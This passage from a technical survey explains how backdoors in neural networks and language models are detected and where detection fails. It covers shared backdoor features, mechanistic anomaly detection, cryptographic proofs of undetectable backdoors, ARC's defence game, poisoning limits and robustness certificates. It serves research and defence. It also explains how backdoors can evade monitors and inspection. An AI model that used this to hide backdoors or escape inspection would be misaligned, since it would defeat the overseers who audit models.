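If different backdoors used the same features, an inspector could learn those features from a known backdoor and look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They ran clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and ranked the autoencoder features by how much their average activation differed between versions.

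The researchers began with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, one that made the model comply with harmful requests, one that made it refuse to work without a password, and one that made it reply with a fixed threat. Five features were each among the ten that changed most for at least two of these backdoors. The researchers then used these features to steer the model on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabelled sentiment and by 79% for the country backdoor. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. The features had less influence on a backdoor inserted by editing weights, where the largest reduction was 42%.

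For detection, they trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor in each base model, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors in that model. The table compares the classifier's average AUROC with the yes-or-no probe's.

| Model | Yes-or-no probe | Classifier on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.66 |
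| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The classifier did better on five of the six models, but its averages include the backdoor it was trained on. Even a score of 0.81 is too low for a useful run-time alarm when triggers are rare. The best single feature for each backdoor usually scored higher, but an inspector wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

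Finding the shared features required triggered prompts, labels and a clean copy of the model, but applying the classifier to a new backdoor required none of them. An inspector could therefore, in principle, prepare the classifier on a test backdoor in the same base model. This would help only if the suspect model's backdoor used the same features, and some backdoors don't. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a model that favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions when the prompt carried a date in 2027. The shared features didn't reliably control this bias, but two other features did, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

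Qin, Hua and colleagues considered the case where an inspector knows the hidden behaviour but not the trigger. Their methods search for a change to the activations that produces the behaviour, then compare that change with autoencoder features to work out what the trigger means. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. The methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

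### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for departures from a model's normal internal processing, so it doesn't require knowing what a backdoor looks like. It flags an output that the model produced in an unusual way, even if the output itself is ordinary. For example, an approval from Snoogle's loan classifier would be suspicious if it had nothing to do with the applicant's finances.

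Suppose that one activation in the classifier tracks income and another tracks the tendency to approve. Let a and b be their values, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that on clean applications they have a correlation ρ of 0.9. A standard measure of how unusual a pair of values is, the Mahalanobis distance, is:

D = √((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²))

A well-paid applicant with a = 1.5 and b = 1.5 has a distance of about 1.5. A triggered application with a = −1.5 and b = 1.5 has a distance of about 6.7, because that combination is rare even though neither value is rare by itself. The bank would need white-box access and a set of applications it trusted to be clean, but it wouldn't need to know the trigger.

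Deciding which activations to monitor is much harder in a large language model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then monitors activations along those directions. The method requires the original model but no examples of anomalous inputs.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model, which they assumed was clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so this reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. The anomaly score for each new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations, added up over the layers. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or having labelled examples.

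The researchers tested it on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they measured the difference as the angle between the two sets of activations, triggered prompts scored on average between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also tended to score highly, which may be more useful to an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. One of the models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some fictional series scored 2.7. An inspector who read the highest-scoring prompts could make a good guess at the trigger.

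This test was easier than a real inspection for two reasons. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. The trigger also had a meaning, whereas no prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so the method can't be expected to find such a trigger unless the test set contains the string itself. The method also only ranks prompts, and some will rank at the top even for a clean model, so a person still has to judge whether they reveal anything.

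The method could complement Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained, and their method could strengthen those signs.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark covering several kinds of attack, found that some detection techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

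Attackers can also train models to suppress the internal signals that a monitor is built to detect. A negative finding therefore means only that one kind of signal was absent on the inputs the inspector tried. If none of those inputs contained the trigger or anything close to it, the activations may have contained no sign of the backdoor.

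## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical method can detect. This goes further than the finding that each detection method so far has missed some backdoors, since a better method might catch those. The proofs cover tests that nobody has invented yet, so they need an exact definition of "undetectable".

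### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues, who came up with the Snoogle example, gave such a definition in 2022. It involves three algorithms:

- Train is the honest procedure. It takes examples and returns a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1 (for the bank, approve or refuse).
- Backdoor also takes examples, but it returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

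Snoogle promises to run Train but runs Backdoor instead, and its profile-cleaning service uses Activate.

A tester A receives a model that came from either Train or Backdoor, and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is:

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

Training involves random choices, so these probabilities are averages over the models each procedure might produce. A tester that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. A tester that flags every model has an advantage of 0, because it flags all the honest models along with the backdoored ones.

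A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. The definitions of "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a security parameter n, which must be smaller than the size of the input. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not.

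The definition has a black-box version, a white-box version, and a weaker version in which the tester sees only average statistics, such as the accuracy the bank measured. An undetectable backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise a tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis cannot detect a white-box undetectable backdoor if they run efficiently and use only the model.

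### The theorems of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box tester can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, websites store passwords in a scrambled form that is quick to produce but should take impractically long to undo. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, so the assumption that they exist is mild.

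The earlier calculations about spot checks covered only random inputs. This theorem also covers a tester who chooses each query based on the previous answers, as a skilled auditor would. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. If the bank found a hundred of Snoogle's cleaned applications, it still couldn't work out how to clean another.

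An inspector who can read the weights may be able to tell that this classifier has a backdoor, since the researchers did not try to hide it from white-box inspection. But no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Trigger reconstruction would therefore fail even if the inspector already knew the model was backdoored.

The white-box theorem gives a stronger guarantee for a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a method called random Fourier features, which produces networks with one hidden layer:

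h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The values gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training changes only the output weights wᵢ. If certain lattice problems are hard, a dishonest trainer can give such a network a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even one with access to all the weights and training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for random networks that use ReLU, under a different assumption. Both results also matter for robustness, because the backdoored network can look exactly like one that resists small changes to its input.

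### Why a working detector would break cryptography

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and one of the hard problems is to estimate the shortest distance between any two of them. A sketch is enough to solve this in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions it appears to be hard enough that designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on it.

Earlier research had connected lattice problems to the task of telling apart two sources of random numbers. The numbers look alike, but those from one source contain a hidden pattern. Any fast way to tell the sources apart would also give a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

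The white-box proof connects this puzzle to backdoor detection. Suppose that a tester flags 60% of backdoored networks and 50% of honest ones. Anyone could then solve the puzzle in four steps:

1. Take numbers from the unknown source.
2. Use them as the random part of a network, and train the rest normally.
3. Run the tester on the network.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with fresh numbers and count the flags.

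If the numbers have no pattern, the networks have no backdoor and the tester should flag about 500 of them. If the numbers have the pattern, the networks are backdoored and the tester should flag about 600. Chance would rarely move either count by more than 50, so the count shows whether the numbers have the pattern. The tester would therefore make it possible to solve lattice problems that experts believe no fast algorithm can solve.

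This kind of argument is called a reduction. It makes no assumptions about how the tester works, so it applies equally to a probe, a scanner or a method not yet invented. But it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and its conclusion would no longer follow if someone found a fast algorithm for them. It also describes only what happens as n grows, so the bank can't use it to work out how large a particular network must be before detection becomes impractical.

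### How much the white-box theorem proves

In this construction the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, which developers would usually train. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Unlike the black-box backdoor, this one is also easy to copy, because anyone who has seen a single triggered input can trigger the backdoor on any other input.

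The bank could rule out this backdoor by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a cryptographic proof that Snoogle had run the agreed algorithm with them. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training alone. The bank would also have to specify the whole algorithm in advance, which it probably couldn't do if it had hired Snoogle for its expertise.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that the 2022 paper never compared what the key holder can do with what everyone else can do. In the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. The tampering is undetectable, but Snoogle has little to sell because customers could fool the classifier without the key.

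*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended white-box undetectability to more kinds of network and to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Such obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Even the models without a backdoor in the theorem have to contain obfuscated programs, so a cautious customer could refuse any model that contains them.

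### Testers with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result in July 2026 that doesn't depend on the tester being efficient. They compare the honest and backdoored procedures by their total variation distance. If p(M) and q(M) are the probability densities with which the two procedures produce a model M, the distance is:

½ ∫ |p(M) − q(M)| dM

This distance is the largest advantage any tester can have, however much computing power it uses. If the distance is 0.1 and half the models are backdoored, the best possible tester is right only 55% of the time.

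For a class of deep networks, the researchers proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor while keeping this distance to about √(m/n), where n is the number of values in the input and m is the number the first layer outputs. If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The researchers also showed that the bound is nearly tight, because a simple test achieves an advantage of the same order. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, this total averages 1,000,000 for honest networks and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, but its standard deviation is about 1,400, so the test would be right about 51% of the time.

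An inspector could judge more accurately with many networks from the same trainer, if each had a new first layer and either all or none of them had a backdoor. But the bank has only one network, and with these figures the inspector would need about 2,200 to reach 95% accuracy.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix with normally distributed entries. It compresses the input, and training never changes it.
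- The remaining layers are "bi-Lipschitz". A small change in what they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, and a large change can't almost disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has some justification. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, limits on sensitivity can make a network more robust, and computers store data with finite precision. But together the constraints exclude most networks in use. A later layer that compresses its input breaks the second constraint because it gives some different inputs the same output. Classifiers usually need such a layer to reduce their input to a few labels.

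For their demonstration, the researchers therefore trained a network to turn pictures of clothes into lists of numbers instead of labels. Its first layer reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. The rough formula gives a distance of √(256/784), or 0.57, which is much too large to rule out detection. The researchers left an exact estimate to future work, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor works but not that it is undetectable at this size.

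Snoogle's key reverses the answer by making a tiny change to the input, whereas this backdoor's key makes a comparatively large change to any input but barely changes the output. This could help someone get an altered picture past a system meant to detect alterations.

The researchers measure the backdoor's strength by dividing the smallest change in output that anyone can efficiently find without the key by the largest change that occurs with it. This ratio grows roughly as 2^(n/m). In the example, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but other factors in the formula make the ratio smaller. Unlike the distance bound, this part of the theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard.

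A tester with unlimited computing power could find such pairs of inputs by trying every possibility. That still wouldn't reveal tampering, because honest networks of this kind contain similar pairs. A dishonest trainer, unlike an honest one, knows where to find such a pair, but the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could also use this knowledge openly, to prove that it had trained a model.

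### Detecting a trigger at run time

All these theorems concern static detection. A run-time monitor has more information, because it also receives the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, analysed this situation as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*.

Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a class F, such as all the classifiers that one architecture can represent. The attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start.

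1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender sees the function's full description and can try it on more random inputs from D. The defender then accepts or rejects the input from step 4.

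The defender wins by accepting the random input or rejecting the trigger. If the attacker breaks the rule in step 3, the defender automatically wins whenever the coin selects f*.

In the bank example, f is an honest loan classifier and x* is a randomly chosen application that the attacker wants approved. If ε is one in a million, f* must agree with f on at least 999,999 of every million applications.

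If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would do no better than guessing. The attacker could take two classifiers that disagree on one application and toss a coin to decide which to call the original, and the defender could not tell from the classifiers which was backdoored. The game rules this out by picking the trigger at random after the attacker chooses f but before it chooses f*. This is also the least realistic part of the game, since Snoogle would choose its own trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges the same weakness in the comparison that motivated the work.

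### When the defender can win

The result depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the functions in F are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which these functions can produce every possible combination of answers.

Suppose F contains every rule of the form "approve if the loan amount is between a and b". For loans of $10,000 and $20,000, one such rule approves both, another approves neither, and others approve only the first or only the second. If we add a loan of $30,000, no rule can approve the $10,000 and $30,000 loans but refuse the $20,000 one. The same is true of any three amounts, so the VC dimension of F is 2. For a neural network, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

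Let d be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least:

1 − 15dε

They also proved that no defender can guarantee a win rate above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or above one half if that is larger. Reliable defence is therefore possible if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of games.

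Rare triggers are the hardest to find with behavioural tests, but here rarity helps the defender. The requirement is very strict for large models, though. If d is a billion, f and f* must disagree on fewer than about one input in 30 billion for the formula to guarantee better results than guessing.

The defender's strategy is to distil and vote. Distilling means training a new function to copy the suspect function's answers. In the example with d = 1,000, the defender trains the new function on the suspect function's answers to about 200,000 random inputs. This is enough data to bring the average error down to 0.5%, but little enough that at least 80% of such samples contain no input on which f and f* disagree. A function trained on one of those samples has learned from none of the answers the backdoor changed, so it is likely to answer as the original would have.

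The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote on the input. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input. In effect, an attacker who keeps ε very small has to use a strange function, and the vote replaces it with a more normal one.

Even with a 98.5% win rate, the defender in this proof may reject up to 1% of clean inputs, which is far too many when triggers are rare. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time. It can be made fast for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn reliably from examples, but the proof includes no such algorithm for neural networks in general.

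### When an efficient defender must lose

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Boolean circuits combine simple logical operations, and ARC describes them as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Under these assumptions, an attacker can produce a backdoored circuit that disagrees with the original only on the trigger. An efficient defender who sees the circuit's complete description and the trigger input does only negligibly better at detecting the backdoor than tossing a coin.

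This worst-case result shows that an attacker can find circuits that defeat every efficient defender, but not that a typical backdoored circuit would do so. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, though trained networks are hard to understand in a looser sense.

Decision trees, by contrast, are easy to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the end of each path, called a leaf, gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵏ follows a given path with k different tests. Suppose a backdoored tree almost always gives the same answer as the original. It can give a different answer on the trigger only if the trigger follows a very long path in at least one of the two trees. A random trigger is unlikely to follow a long path in the original, because most inputs follow short paths in a tree with few leaves.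 The long path is therefore probably in the backdoored tree.

The defender can reject any input that follows too long a path. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, a defender who rejects paths with 17 or more different questions wins at least 99% of games if ε is below one in ten billion. This check takes about as long as running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses information about how the function reached its answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do something similar for neural networks. The researchers want more defences of this kind but warn that they may need to be sophisticated. They give an example of a backdoored logical formula in which no single step receives an unusual combination of values, even when the input is the trigger.

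### Why data poisoning is different

The attackers in these proofs control the random numbers, write the weights directly or choose the whole function, and none relies on ordinary data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that poisoned labels alone cannot give a backdoor the same kind of protection from detection.

Let V be the rule that defines triggers, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for other inputs. In the attacks that Kaneko considers, the model learns about V only from the labels of its training examples. If the attack succeeds, the model recognises triggers that were not in its training data, so the training procedure is a method for learning V from labelled examples. An inspector with the same number of such examples could run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of V. If no efficient method can learn V, poisoning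 can't plant it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave the attacker and the inspector equal numbers of examples. Two of the trigger rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The remaining rules came from published attacks.

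| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Inspector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's accuracy is how well the backdoored model separates new triggers from other new inputs, and guessing would score 50%. With the secret combination, the models classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule, so neither the attack nor the reconstruction worked. However, half of all lists were triggers under both number rules, while triggers for a typical backdoor are rare.

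The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The inspector needs labelled examples that include triggers, and the bank has none. Kaneko tried to get around this by using Piccolo, a trigger-reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers for the inspector to test on the backdoored model. The attacker's rule required all of its secret strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this approach worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the inspector needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo was also given the attacker's target output, which a real inspector might not know.

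What an inspector can hope to detect therefore depends partly on who planted the backdoor. An outsider who only poisons labels can't make the trigger rule harder to learn than it was to plant, but a dishonest trainer like Snoogle is not limited to poisoning labels.

### What the theorems leave open

The white-box theorems for networks establish little about models whose developers train every layer in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a recent result for pre-trained image classifiers that may narrow this gap, though it guarantees undetectability only against efficient testers. The 2024 result for large language models requires even the models without backdoors to contain obfuscated programs. These proofs show neither that a backdoor in an ordinary language model could escape every efficient inspector with access to the weights, nor that an inspector could always find one. Microsoft's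 scanner doesn't contradict the proofs, because it worked on backdoors planted through fine-tuning.

Inspectors who watch the training might do better, depending on what they see. Neither the training data nor a list of the random numbers would expose the white-box backdoor of 2022, because the inspector would also have to know whether the numbers came from an honest source. The attacker in the proof about Boolean circuits also uses a secret key, and a defender with that key could easily recognise the trigger.

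ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. Evaluators embedded in a company might have something similar, but they would need to know that the record was complete. An owner without such evidence might still be able to make a model safer, since *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

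## What robustness tests and certificates do not cover

A model's owner might be able to make a backdoor useless without detecting it. Snoogle's trigger is a tiny change to a loan application, so if tiny changes could never alter the bank's decision, Snoogle would have no working trigger to sell. Robustness researchers try to provide guarantees of this kind, although most of their work concerns adversarial examples rather than planted triggers.

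A classifier f is robust at an input x for changes up to radius r if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The meaning of r depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another common measure is the largest change to any single value, such as one pixel's brightness.

To judge a whole classifier, researchers use the robust loss:

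average over (x, y) of the maximum of ℓ(f(x + Δ), y) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ r

Here y is the correct answer, and ℓ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The robust loss is then the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed change. Snoogle's classifier could misjudge only 1% of ordinary applications and still have a robust loss of 100%, because the key works on every application.

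An empirical test searches for a change that breaks the model. A certificate is a proof that no such change exists within the radius.

### What a search can miss

The standard way to search for failures on images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the model's error and moves it back within the allowed radius if it goes outside. Even when PGD finds no failure, a better search might.

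Adversarial training teaches a model to answer correctly on altered inputs, and the fast version creates each alteration in a single step. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained this way. At an early stage of training, it classified 34.3% of images correctly after a single-step attack and 26.0% after a ten-step PGD attack. Later, it scored 76.6% on the single-step test and zero on the ten-step test. An inspector who used only the single-step test would have concluded that robustness had more than doubled, when the network had lost all its robustness to the ten-step attack.

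Zhao and colleagues argue that the network had learned to treat the single-step alterations as triggers because they carried a pattern that revealed the correct class, although nobody had planted this behaviour. The analogy with backdoors is imperfect, since these triggers led to correct answers, but it explains why the network did so well on one test and so badly on the other.

PGD is also a poor way to look for a planted trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues used it to alter clean images fed to backdoored vision transformers that sorted pictures into 100 classes, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Only 0.2% of the altered images ended up in the attacker's class when the trigger was a faint second picture, and 2 to 4% did when it was a slight warping. The activations suggested that PGD had partly rediscovered some of the subtlest triggers, including the warping,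 but not the visible patches. It could hardly have found the patches, which change some pixels by far more than 8/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for models of any size. Instead of asking the model f about x, the owner asks it about many copies of x with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The result is a new classifier:

g(x) = the class that f(x + ε) is most likely to give, where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ

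Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. A theorem published by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019 guarantees that g gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Vafa (2026) uses this form in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT.

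The theorem works because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the two-class case, if the input moves by a distance D, p_A can fall at most to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ)

In the example, moving the input by 1 can reduce p_A from 0.99 to 0.63, which is still a majority. At a distance of 1.16, p_A can fall to 0.5, so the guarantee ends there. The guarantee doesn't depend on any assumptions about f, so it applies even if Snoogle built f.

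A small sticker can change an image by more than this radius. A 3×3 patch on a colour image covers 27 values, three for each pixel. If each can change by up to 1, the full range from dark to bright, the patch can move the image by up to √27, or about 5.2. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover a change that large. The patch might still fail against the smoothed model, but the owner has no guarantee of that. Triggers spread over the whole picture can exceed the radius too. Changing every value of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255, which is barely visible, moves it by 1.74.

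With p_A at 0.99, extending the radius to 5.2 would require σ to be about 2.2. The noise would be more than twice the difference between dark and bright, and would hide the picture. Keeping σ at 0.5 and proving a higher p_A is also impractical, because the owner can only estimate p_A by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the 3/n rule from the bank's spot checks lets the owner be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37. Reaching 5.2 would take more than 10²⁵ copies.

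A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a backdoored model still labels a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign when noise is added to the image, the smoothed model can receive a valid certificate for that wrong answer.

### A backdoored model that looks robust

Smoothing creates a new model. A customer might prefer to have someone certify the model that the trainer delivered, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to this. Their argument has two premises:

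1. An ideal training method produces only robust classifiers, which have no adversarial examples within some radius.
2. A dishonest trainer can give this method an undetectable backdoor whose key changes the answer on any input while staying within that radius.

Every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from one that has no backdoor and no adversarial examples.

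Under these premises, an efficient verifier that is sound, meaning that it almost never certifies a classifier that isn't robust, must also fail to certify almost all the honest classifiers, even though every one of them is robust. Soundness means that it can certify almost none of the backdoored classifiers, which aren't robust. If it certified 90% of the honest ones, its decisions would distinguish honest classifiers from backdoored ones with an advantage of about 0.9, which the second premise rules out.

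How much this rules out depends on the verifier's access. The black-box theorem applies to every training method, so the argument holds in full for a verifier that can only send queries. With white-box access, the second premise has been proved only for a few kinds of network, and the first premise fails for the main example. Bogdanov and colleagues pointed out a search that works without a key. This search must find adversarial examples in the honest networks too, or it would expose the backdoor. The honest networks were therefore not robust, and a verifier would be right to refuse them.

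Some white-box verifiers can certify honest models. Interval bound propagation, for example, calculates the range of values that each layer could produce if the input changed within a set limit. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) used it to train a network on handwritten digits and could certify its answers on 84.1% of test images. Because the method can certify honestly trained networks, nobody can give that training method a backdoor that both works on every input within the certified limit and escapes efficient white-box inspection.

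A backdoor whose trigger exceeds the limit remains possible, and Weng and colleagues planted one. Their trigger was a 3×3 patch that could change a pixel by more than the limit of 0.4. It succeeded on 92.4% of test images in the network with certificates, compared with 36.3% in a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Smoothing a model that nobody trusts

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose avoiding the problem by having the owner do the smoothing. The bank then doesn't need to certify Snoogle's classifier, because the guarantee applies to the bank's own averaged version of it.

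Suppose the trigger is a loan amount that ends in 37. The bank makes 1,000 copies of the application, adds random noise with a standard deviation of $500 to the amount in each, rounds to the nearest dollar and runs the classifier on each copy. About one copy in 100 will end in 37 whether or not the original did, so a cleaned application has no advantage. But the smoothed classifier can no longer distinguish sharply between a request for $20,000 and one for $20,500.

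Their theorem describes this trade-off for models that give a score between −1 and 1. After smoothing, two inputs at a distance D have scores that differ by at most:

(e√2/σ) × D, or about 3.84 × D/σ

Under some conditions on the data, smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in the input and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes with distance. If d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, an average error of 0.1 could rise to 0.3, while a change of only 0.065 in the input could still move the score by 0.25. These are worst-case limits, and the actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller. The limit on how far an input change can move the score requires no assumptions about the model or the data, so the bank can smooth the classifier and then measure how much accuracy it has lost.

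The noise has to be large compared with the trigger. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and the bank can add more noise only until the classifier becomes useless on ordinary applications. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend the method with caution. They suggest that people might notice large changes by other means, which is plausible for a photograph covered in noise but less plausible for a small sticker.

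### Certificates that include the training data

Ordinary smoothing takes the trained model as given. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead certifies training and use together. A procedure is (R, ρ)-robust at a test input if its answer stays the same after up to R changes to the training data and a change of up to ρ to the input. (R here is a number of training examples, not the smoothing radius.)

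One way to achieve this is to divide the training data into N parts and train a separate model on each. An attacker who changes R examples can then influence at most R of the N models. The owner adds noise to the test input and combines the models' answers. If q = 1 − R/N is the share of models that the attacker can't influence, the paper's theorem implies that with two classes the answer is safe when:

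q × Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/q) − ρ/σ) > ½

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and 100 models, the radius ρ can be up to about 1.07 if the attacker changes 10 training examples and up to 0.58 if the attacker changes 40, compared with 1.16 without poisoning.

This certificate fits data poisoning better than ordinary smoothing does, but it is far from practical for large models. Certifying against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require training more than 500 separate language models, each on a small fraction of the text. The paper reports tests on only two sets of small images and notes that the certificates can require training many models and can reduce accuracy. They also require the owner to control the training, so they wouldn't help the bank, which outsourced it.

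### Whether adversarial training helps

An owner who can't get a useful certificate may settle for adversarial training, which tries to reduce the robust loss directly. This trains the model to ignore alterations, but it can also make the model more vulnerable to triggers. In 2020, Weng and colleagues tested a deliberately weak attack in which the poisoned images kept their correct labels. Adversarial training made the attack much more successful on all three image collections they tried.

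They suggest that an adversarially trained model relies more on features that small changes can't destroy, such as a patch. But adversarial training also made a subtler trigger more effective. This trigger removed the blue from part of the picture, and the explanation doesn't obviously cover it. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper recommended a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and so learn triggers more readily when the triggers always appear with the same class.

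Adversarial training clearly helped in another experiment. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the backdoor always succeeded after ordinary training on poisoned data, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports the same figures, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

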